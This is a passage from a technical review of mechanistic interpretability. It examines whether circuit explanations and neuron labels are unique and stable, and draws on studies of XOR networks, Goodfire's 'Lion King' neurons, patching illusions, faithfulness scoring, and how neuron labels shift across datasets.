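and the trace, tr(R), of a random rotation is usually close to zero. In Pythia's 512 dimensions, this predicts a distance of √1024 = 32.00, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. This suggests that separately trained models have no preferred coordinates in common, but it isn't evidence that they share a mechanism, because models with different mechanisms could have unrelated coordinates too.

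The recovery of the SAE's accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. McCann gave the bracket network's SAE random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations, and the SAE explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance, compared with 98 to 99 per cent for the rotated activations of other seeds. A high score therefore mostly shows that the two sets of activations have a similar overall shape, and is little help in determining whether they contain the same features.

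More specific tests gave weaker results. In Pythia, after rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one seed and in another ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 across layers. In the bracket network, McCann aligned pairs of seeds and compared the effects of ablating each of ten components. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the 0.99 threshold McCann had set in advance. The seeds had the same input and output weights, which should have made them easier to align.

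One of the Pythia results is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Before any rotation, SAE features from different seeds matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the seeds' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.2. The cosines may be high because the SAEs started from the same initial weights and moved little during training, but that is a guess.

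Results on neurons give another reason to doubt the strongest version of the claim, that retrained networks are exact rotated copies of each other. Rotating h and the weights that read it doesn't change any neuron's activation, so all the neurons in two such copies would match. Gurnee and colleagues found that very few neurons matched in GPT-2 and a larger Pythia model. Retrained networks might still pass similar information between layers in rotated form but use different neurons to produce it, which is roughly how McCann explains the differences in their weights.

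This narrower version would still be useful, because researchers could transfer SAE features or steering vectors to a new model by rotating them. McCann's steering experiments don't show that this works, because McCann applied the vectors to models trained from other seeds without rotating them. McCann also worked alone as an independent researcher and tested only small models, leaving those with more than 10 billion parameters to future work.

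### How much does a shared algorithm tell us?

Any two networks that solve the same task have something in common if we describe them loosely enough. "It adds the numbers correctly" is true of every successful modular-addition network, but it doesn't explain how the network adds them. The claim that an algorithm is stable is only worth making if the description of the algorithm predicts something that could turn out to be false, such as which inputs cause errors or what an ablation will do.

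The claim has good support by that standard in small arithmetic networks of a fixed design, if it covers a family of possible circuits rather than a specific one. In language models, the best support is for indirect object identification in Pythia, during training and across model sizes. The claim fails for the same task when we compare Pythia with GPT-2.

Mechanisms can also differ between training runs of the same kind of model. Biderman and colleagues cite several studies in which even high-level mechanisms varied widely, causing the networks to behave differently in unusual cases.

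The most direct test for language models would be to reverse-engineer the circuit for indirect object identification in each of the ten available seeds of a Pythia model, then check whether the same three steps explain all ten. None of these studies did that. The result would be easiest to interpret if each trained network had only one circuit for the task, which is doubtful.

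## Within one trained network, is the explanation unique?

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if a trained network could contain only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) list examples of this wording from several well-known circuit papers and test the assumption behind it. They use a term from statistics, calling an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that meets the agreed criteria for a given behaviour and method of explanation. The network's weights stay the same throughout, so retraining plays no part.

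### Two readings of the same weights

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one is 1. A blog post about the study, *Paper Spotlight* (2025), describes a network that computes XOR with three hidden neurons. Neuron h₁ copies the first input, h₂ copies the second, and h₃ switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output neuron switches on when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is above ½.

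| Inputs | Hidden neurons that switch on | h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second is 1 | h₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first is 1 | h₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | All three | 0 | 0 |

In the post's example, two students interpret these weights. Alice notices that h₁ − h₃ is 1 when only the first input is 1, and that h₂ − h₃ is 1 when only the second input is 1. The output is 1 if either expression is 1, so she calls the output neuron an OR gate. Bob notices that 1 − h₃ is 1 unless both inputs are 1 (a NAND gate), and that h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is 1 if at least one input is 1 (an OR gate). The output is 1 only if both expressions are 1, so he calls the same neuron an AND gate.

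Alice's condition is (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃) > ½ and Bob's is (1 − h₃) + (h₁ + h₂ − h₃) > 1½, and both rearrange to h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ > ½. Alice and Bob have grouped the same sum in two ways, so they can't disagree about any neuron's activation or its weight in the sum, only about which gate to name the output neuron after. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than the post's conclusion that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective.

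### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. A network this small has few enough circuits that a computer can test all of them.

They first looked for circuits by testing every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, with the rest of the network deleted. They called a subset a perfect circuit if it gave the right answer on all the test data, and they found 85 of these in one network.

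They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. They counted activations above a chosen threshold as 1 and those below it as 0, then checked which gates fitted the results. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across the network.

Other researchers instead start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One formula for XOR is "at least one input is 1, and not both". To find the neuron that represents "not both", a researcher runs the network on one input and replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a second input. Suppose the first input is (0, 1) and the second is (1, 1). In the formula, "not both" changes from 1 to 0, which changes the output from 1 to 0. If the network's output changes the same way, the neuron passes the test for that pair of inputs.

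XOR has four possible inputs, which make 16 ordered pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the network and the formula agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas on the network with 85 circuits and found 159 ways to place the formulas' steps in the network that gave a perfect score. Both formulas had perfect placements, so the test didn't identify a unique algorithm or location. In a second network of the same size, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity.

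| Result | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tried | 2 | 56 |
| Perfect placements | 159 | 12 |

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the least sparse circuits to save computing time. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement.

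Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. This makes sense if a network with more tasks has fewer spare neurons. Language models perform far more tasks than these networks but also have far more neurons, so we can't tell from the toy results which effect would be stronger.

Better training didn't make the explanation unique. Training networks to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

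Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, so they searched only its last layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 perfect circuits there. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they searched was no bigger than the XOR networks, so this isn't much evidence about what happens at scale.

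### How different are the alternatives?

These counts overstate the disagreement. The study lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in the second network, and they differ mainly in how they label two neurons in the first hidden layer, P and Q. Each neuron's activation is high when both inputs are 0, middling when one input is 1, and low when both are 1. With a low threshold, P is 0 only when both inputs are 1, so it is a NAND gate. With a higher threshold, P is 1 only when both inputs are 0, so it is a NOR gate. Half the interpretations label P as NAND and Q as NOR, and the other half do the reverse.

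Many of the remaining differences have no consequences. If P is NAND and Q is NOR, P can never be 0 while Q is 1, because Q is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and then P is also 1. One neuron in the next layer is 1 exactly when P is 1. We can label it either "P" or "P or Q", since the labels differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1. The study counts these labels as separate interpretations. If we group the 24 interpretations by the values their gates actually take, six remain.

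The four formulas that fitted this network all amount to "at least one, and not both". Two of them are the other two with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, and one pair adds a redundant step to the other. The location of "at least one" is more ambiguous, since either of two neurons in the first layer could represent it.

So this network may have only one algorithm worth distinguishing, part of which can be found in more than one place. Grouping the 45,543 interpretations of the first network in the same way would probably leave far fewer, but it is unlikely to leave only one, because a choice like the one between NAND and NOR would remain.

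### The Lion King neurons

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so researchers usually select a group of components and show that changing them changes the model's answer.

This approach received a lot of attention in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are interpretable after all. Cammarata, who works at the American AI startup Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. He thinks researchers, including himself, misread the best-known polysemantic neurons. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now describes the neuron for cat faces and car fronts as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines that also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He believes neurons usually gain extra meanings by branching out from an earlier one. For example, a neuron for the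 letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

In newer models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and each sign is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

Some reports compared the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7 per cent was for GPT-2 XL. Cammarata's new estimate for that model is about 70 per cent, based on a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

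Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. He also worries that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does can't be sure they understand all of it, because it may do something else in combination with other neurons.

Even if every neuron had a clear label, we would still need to know which ones produce a given answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment on this from Goodfire's essay. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. Reaching that answer requires identifying the hero as Simba and then recalling who killed his father. When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed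 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

Arora and colleagues had already changed a model's answers about state capitals by steering small sets of neurons that encode the step from a city to its state. Both experiments are good evidence that a particular group of neurons can control an answer, but they don't show that no other group can.

Other studies of neurons from November 2026 give reasons to expect alternative explanations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also argue for studying neurons directly, but they report that models store facts in a distributed way. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that usually have concise descriptions.

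Yet a "sparse" set of neurons can still be far larger than a group of 18. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its prediction loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models got larger, but the total number of neurons grew about twentyfold.

### How many of the neurons are necessary?

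Yavuz tested whether an entire group of neurons is needed to change an answer. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Qwen3-32B didn't fit in the available GPU memory, so Yavuz used models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and selected new groups of neurons. The results are therefore not direct evidence about Goodfire's 18.

Each test measures the margin m, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for one wrong answer. If m₀ is the margin before the intervention and m(S) is the margin after changing the neurons in subset S, the effect is

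Δ(S) = m₀ − m(S)

The answer flips when Δ(S) is greater than m₀. If m₀ is 5, for example, an intervention that lowers the margin by 2 leaves the answer unchanged, while one that lowers it by 6 flips the answer.

The first task shows how a group of neurons can look important for the wrong reason. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons would seem to help the model recall capitals.

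Yavuz then replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of only 0.12. A neuron like this works much like a fixed bias. Later layers depend on it, so setting it to zero does damage, but its activation doesn't indicate whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm.

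The random-neuron control shows that the selected neurons matter more than most. Only the swap tests whether they carry information about the particular question, and Yavuz found no sign that they do. Goodfire used random neurons as its control. Since Goodfire doesn't explain in its write-up how it removed the 18 neurons, we can't tell how much of the effect came from information about *The Lion King*. The switch to "Simba" rather than to an unrelated word is at least a sign of relevant content.

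The second task used two-step questions, which Yavuz calls chains, like the Lion King riddle. For each one, Yavuz asked the model only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. This usually made the model give the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

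| Model | Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer (range, median) | Flipped chains with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in many chains two groups with no neurons in common could each do so. In the Lion King chain, the smallest group that changed the answer had 4 neurons in the Qwen model, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma.

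Two separate groups of neurons can be parts of the same mechanism. Suppose all 12 neurons do the same job and patching each one lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, patching any 4 neurons flips the answer. There are 495 such groups, and we can divide the 12 neurons into three that don't overlap. If the margin is 8, flipping the answer takes 9 neurons, and any two groups of 9 must overlap. The circuit looks replaceable when the margin is 3 and unique when it is 8, even though the neurons do the same thing in both cases.

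Yavuz's results fit this picture fairly well. The summed effects of the individual neurons, scaled down slightly, explained 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets. Non-overlapping groups existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

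The 12 selected neurons were fairly specific to their own chain, since they had much weaker effects on other chains. But part of the patch's effect is general disruption. Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question, which supplies no information about Simba, also reduced the margin by around 85 to 92 per cent.

This is a pilot study by one author, with at most 11 chains per model and one random group per question. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping groups from the margins and didn't check that the model would write the new answer. But Yavuz cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that also found alternatives in pretrained large language models, where structurally different circuits for the same task were all sparse and faithful.

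### Components that take over

The experiments above rest on the assumption that a component's effect is fixed, but some components compensate when others are removed, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads, attention heads that take over a job when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer, later layers compensated for part of the loss, a response they named the Hydra effect.

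An invented example shows how this complicates the idea of a circuit. Suppose a main head adds 2 units to the score for "Mary", a backup head adds nothing, and the rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 3. If we ablate the main head, the backup contributes 1.5, so the total falls only to 2.5. Ablating the backup alone leaves the total at 3. Ablating both reduces it to 1.

Ablating the main head alone has an effect of 0.5, ablating the backup alone has no effect, and ablating both has an effect of 2. Whether the backup belongs in the circuit depends on what we want to explain. An account of how the model produced "Mary" can leave it out because it contributes nothing to the normal run, but someone who wants to stop the model from producing "Mary" has to include it.

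### Patches that create a new pathway

An intervention can also produce an effect through components that normally do nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 for methods that patch a direction across several neurons.

Take two neurons, U and V. U is −1 when the right name is John and 1 when it is Mary, but no later component uses U. V is 0 on all normal inputs, but if it were 1, later layers would raise the score for "Mary". The model really gets the name from somewhere else. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights U and V equally, copying it from a Mary run into a John run. The activations (U, V) are (1, 0) in the Mary run and (−1, 0) in the John run, so the difference is (2, 0). The part of this difference that lies along the chosen direction is (1, 1). Adding it to the John run gives

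(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

V is now 1, and the model's answer moves towards "Mary". The patch has moved information from U, which has no effect on the output, into V, which is normally silent, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to represent the name. Patching each neuron separately would expose the mistake. Neither patch would change the answer, because U doesn't affect the output and V has the same value in both runs.

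Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, defending distributed alignment search, a method that uses gradient descent to find directions that match the steps of an algorithm. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued in part that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour, whatever pathway is involved. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side states what its explanation is for.

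That works for someone who only wants to steer the model. The direction in the example above controls the model well, but it gives a false account of how the model normally finds the name.

The problem gets worse when researchers look for patterns more complicated than directions. An alignment map translates a network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any function, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

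The reason is that a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself. If each input leaves a different pattern of activations, the map can identify the input from its pattern, calculate whatever value the algorithm needs, and translate the result back into activations that give the required output. The match would be perfect even if the network never computed that value. In one demonstration, randomly initialised language models couldn't do indirect object identification but still matched an algorithm for it perfectly.

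A perfect alignment score is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts the map in advance, for example to single neurons or linear directions. That restriction assumes something about how networks represent information. Méloux and colleagues' placements used simple groups of neurons in a tiny network and still weren't unique, so restricting the map reduces the number of explanations but doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

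### Choosing the circuit with the best score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual scores sometimes favour the wrong circuit, so when several circuits pass a test, researchers can't reliably choose between them by keeping the one with the highest score.

A standard test of faithfulness keeps a circuit, replaces the signals from the rest of the model with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt, and compares the output with that of the intact model. But the replacements also feed into the circuit, so its components receive inputs they may never get in normal use. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. A circuit can score well because it works on these artificial inputs.

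One experiment compared published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models with alternatives of the same size, made by replacing some of each circuit's components with components from outside it. It scored every circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's on one set of prompts. On a second set, it measured how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, always replacing activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better score on the first set did worse on the second.

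| Task | Misranked with other prompts' activations | With averages | With zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

When activations were replaced with zeros, the score for choosing a later year ranked pairs of circuits no better than chance, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 percentage points worse than the ones they were paired with. When activations from other prompts were used instead, the errors were rarer and the difference was only 1.2 to 4.0 points.

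Some of the smaller errors arise because a score based on probabilities and a test based on answers sometimes disagree, even without any distortion. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 51 per cent and "John" 49 per cent, and a circuit reverses them. The KL divergence, the standard measure of distance between the outputs, is only about 0.0008, but the answer is now wrong. If the model gives "Mary" 95 per cent and a circuit gives "Mary" 60 per cent, the distance is about 0.33, but the answer is still right.

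Distortion seems to explain part of the problem. Geng and colleagues selected 100 stubborn misrankings, and restoring some of the signals from the intact model corrected 96 of them. They also compared circuits from four automatic discovery methods. Even with activations from other prompts, the score misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

Their test of behaviour also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it has the same weakness as the scores they criticise. It measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers under one kind of replacement, which isn't quite the same as whether the model uses that circuit. Still, the high error rates when zeros are the replacement are a good reason not to treat a small difference in faithfulness as proof that one circuit is the real one. Two analysts can also find different circuits because they chose different replacements.

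Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either. They also doubt that a researcher should reject a completely different account only because it has one extra node.

### Can several explanations be true together?

One reply is that the explanations are compatible. Scientists often accept more than one description of the same system, and if a network has redundant parts, correct descriptions of those parts don't contradict each other.

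Méloux and colleagues tried to rule out this reply in advance by holding the question and the method fixed. They point out that explanations can coexist harmlessly when they answer different questions or describe a system at different levels of detail. They count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

That definition is too strict for redundant parts. In the second XOR network, either of two neurons could represent "at least one input is 1", and both interpretations can be true. The circuit with 24 interpretations contains only two of the three first-layer neurons and still computes XOR by itself, so one of the three is redundant.

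The reply also works for most of Yavuz's results. "Patching these four neurons flips the answer" is compatible with "patching those other four flips it". We can combine them into a better explanation, in which a dozen neurons each push towards one answer and the answer changes when enough of them change. The claim that the model gets "Scar" from the first four neurons alone would be false.

But the labels NAND and NOR for neuron P can't both be right if each is meant to describe what P contributes to the network's output. We can test the labels on the input (0, 1), for which the right output is 1, by setting P to the activation it has on (0, 0). If P works as a NAND gate, its value should be 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 1. If P works as a NOR gate, its value changes from 0 to 1. The next layer then receives the same values as it would for (0, 0), so the output should fall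 to 0.

Méloux and colleagues' second method performs tests of this kind. If their two lists number the neurons the same way, the results favour NOR, because the perfect placements link P to "at least one" (NOR with its labels swapped) and Q to "both", and none reverses the two. A second criterion can therefore rule out half of the interpretations the first allowed. This supports their suggestion, taken from work by Vilas and colleagues, that researchers should test an explanation against several criteria instead of optimising one.

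Redundancy doesn't make the patching illusion a correct explanation either, because the model doesn't normally read the name from the mixture of U and V, however well the patch works.

The reply therefore holds for claims that a group of components is sufficient for a behaviour, but not for claims that the group is the only mechanism. The difference matters to an engineer who deletes a circuit to remove a behaviour, because a redundant part or a backup head may keep producing it. For experiments on groups of neurons, Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of all the subsets that work, the original margin, and the result of swapping in activations from other questions. With those figures, a reader could tell whether "these 18 neurons" are the only set of 18 that works or one of many.

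## Do explanations survive changes to the input or the test data?

Explanations of a frozen network often change when researchers show it different inputs. A neuron's label depends on which texts or images the analyst looked at, and the features most active on a sentence can change when a synonym replaces one word. Some of this instability comes from the methods and some from the networks, which may process a reworded sentence differently.

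### Labels from the strongest activations

When an analyst labels a neuron by what its top ten or so inputs have in common, the label can be right only if the data set contains the inputs that matter.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this kind of labelling on four collections of sentences. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to those that began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, it responded most strongly to those in which characters took things out of pockets and briefcases. An analyst with only one of these collections would have found a clear label, but a different one depending on the collection.

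Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators found a shared pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets and 14 per cent of the random ones. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The paper reports a small sample of 25 neurons, but its counts for the separate collections also add up to 25, so the average may be based on fewer neurons.

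The annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the top-ten sets for random directions, a null baseline that the neurons did not beat. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so those furthest out in any direction tend to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the topic at the edge differs between datasets. A few unusual sentences recur across the top-ten sets. In the Quora data, the most distant 1 per cent of sentences filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

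These "neurons" were coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence, not units of an MLP block. These coordinates are largely arbitrary, so it is not very surprising that they looked no more meaningful than random directions. The result shows that a convincing set of top ten examples is weak evidence for a label, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons would fail the same comparison.

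Some meanings did carry over between collections of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five equal groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs of a word and a neuron, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

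### Images made to order

Vision researchers can avoid relying on a data set by creating the input themselves. In feature visualisation, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to increase a neuron's activation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found that the resulting image can be a poor guide to how the network handles real photographs.

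They first showed that a neuron's visualisation can be completely unrelated to how the neuron responds to photographs. They built a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, then passes on one neuron's activation for photographs and another's for synthetic images. With copies of this circuit in the last layer of Inception-V1, they could give every neuron some other neuron's visualisation, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another image network, ResNet-50, they used a different method to make all 512 visualisations in one layer nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

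Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1, since ordinary networks haven't been tampered with. If the image made for the "cat" neuron captures what cat photographs have in common, it should activate similar units in the earlier layers to those that cat photographs activate. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant "as similar as two photographs of the same class" and 0 meant "as similar as photographs of different classes". The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The test covers the final-layer neurons of one network, but those are the easiest neurons to check because we already know what they should detect.

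Geirhos and colleagues also prove that for neural networks in general, no rule for predicting a neuron's activations from its strongest and weakest inputs can guarantee a smaller maximum error than always guessing the midpoint of its activation range. For example, suppose two neurons' activations rise with brightness, from 0 for a completely dark image to 1 for a completely bright one. One might stay near 0 until the image is almost fully bright, while the other jumps to nearly 1 as soon as there is any light. They have the same strongest and weakest inputs but respond in opposite ways to almost everything else.

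This is a worst-case result, and real neurons may be much more predictable. But it applies equally to a list of the ten photographs that activate a neuron most, which also shows only one end of the neuron's range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

Zhou and colleagues showed how a small shift in an activation threshold changes the selected images. They propose replacing the threshold with weights that grow smoothly with activation, which reduced the effect of such a shift by 25 to 54 per cent in their toy test. But the weights still apply to a starting collection of images, so a different collection could give a different label.

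### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how much data an analyst needs before trusting a neuron's label. They point out that labelling a neuron resembles training a network in reverse, because the analyst searches for a human concept that matches the neuron instead of a network that matches human labels. Much of the existing statistical theory about when a match on a sample holds for new data therefore applies to labelling too.

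Let f be the neuron, C a finite list of candidate concepts, and sim(f, c) the similarity between the neuron and concept c over all possible inputs. The analyst can't measure sim directly, so they estimate it from n test inputs and choose the concept with the highest estimate, ŝim. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|ŝim(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r for every concept c in C

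The size of r depends on the measure of similarity. If it is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept are both on or both off, then

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

where |C| is the number of concepts. The chosen label can be worse than the best one by at most 2r, because the analyst may overestimate the chosen concept by r and underestimate the best by r.

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the chosen label's accuracy is within 0.046 of the best. With 100 images, the gap could be as large as 0.46. The guarantee weakens only slowly as the list of concepts grows, because |C| appears inside a logarithm.

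Even a margin of 0.046 can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the neuron is on for 5 per cent of images and some concept matches it perfectly, with an accuracy of 1. The guaranteed accuracy is then at least 0.954. A concept that never appears in any image has an accuracy of 0.95, because it agrees with the neuron on the 95 per cent of images where the neuron is off, so the guarantee only barely rules it out as a label.

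Jaccard overlap (called "intersection over union" in vision research) avoids this problem, because a concept that never appears scores 0. But it uses only the images where the neuron is on or the concept is present, so if the neuron is on for 500 of the 10,000 images, the possible gap grows to about 0.21. In simulations with a concept present in one image in a thousand, accuracy gave the most precise estimates, and recall (the share of the concept's images on which the neuron is on) was among the least precise. An analyst therefore has to choose between a measure that can be estimated precisely and one that separates good labels from bad.

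The theorem also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the analyst cares about. It therefore covers a second sample from Wikipedia, but not a switch from Wikipedia to novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues used collections of about 59,000 to 204,000 sentences, and neuron 221 still seemed to mean something different in each. More data from the same source would make an analyst more certain of a label that is wrong in general.

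### Resampling the test data

Yan and colleagues measure stability directly with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. They draw new data sets from the original, each the same size as the original, with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They label the neuron once with each data set and count how often each label appears. They then add labels to a set, most common first, until it covers a chosen share of the runs. If 100 runs give "dog" 60 times, "fur" 36 times and "grass" 4 times, a 95 per cent threshold gives the set {dog, fur}.

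They tested two methods for labelling neurons on networks trained to classify photographs. NetDissect compares a neuron's activations with image regions that people have marked and named. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so it can choose from a much wider vocabulary.

| Network | Method | Share of runs with the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
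|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | NetDissect | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | NetDissect | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | NetDissect | 27.8% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.6 |

These figures set a minimum for the average flip rate, because the probability that two runs agree is never higher than the share of the most common label. For NetDissect, the minimum is 0.09 on ViT-B/16 and 0.72 on ConvNeXt-Base. Stability depends on the network as well as the method, so neither method is simply the more stable one. An analyst who tested NetDissect only on ViT-B/16 and assumed the result carried over would greatly overestimate its stability on ConvNeXt-Base.

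A flip rate counts every change of label equally, although some changes are less serious than others. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of images from 100 to 50,000, CLIP-Dissect's labels for one neuron included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", which all suit a neuron that responds to writing on signs. Another neuron's labels included "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture", and the last would mislead anyone who relied on it.

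Yan and colleagues also offer a guarantee that the set contains the right label. It requires that the right label is on the list of candidates and beats every other candidate by some margin Δ. If the measure is accuracy, the theorem limits the probability that a single run picks the wrong label to

p = 2|C| e^(−nΔ²/2)

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a margin of 0.05, p is 0.7 per cent, and a set of labels that covers 95 of 100 runs has about a 99.9 per cent chance of containing the right one. If the margin is 0.04, p rises to 67 per cent and the guarantee becomes useless. An analyst doesn't know the margin, and it will often be tiny when the list of concepts contains near-synonyms.

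The proof also assumes that each run uses a fresh sample of images, but all the runs reuse the same original data set. If that data set happens to favour the wrong label, most of the runs will produce it. The sets of labels are still useful, because a neuron with seven labels in its set clearly doesn't have an established one. But a single stable label shows only that the label doesn't depend on a few particular images.

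### Rewording a sentence

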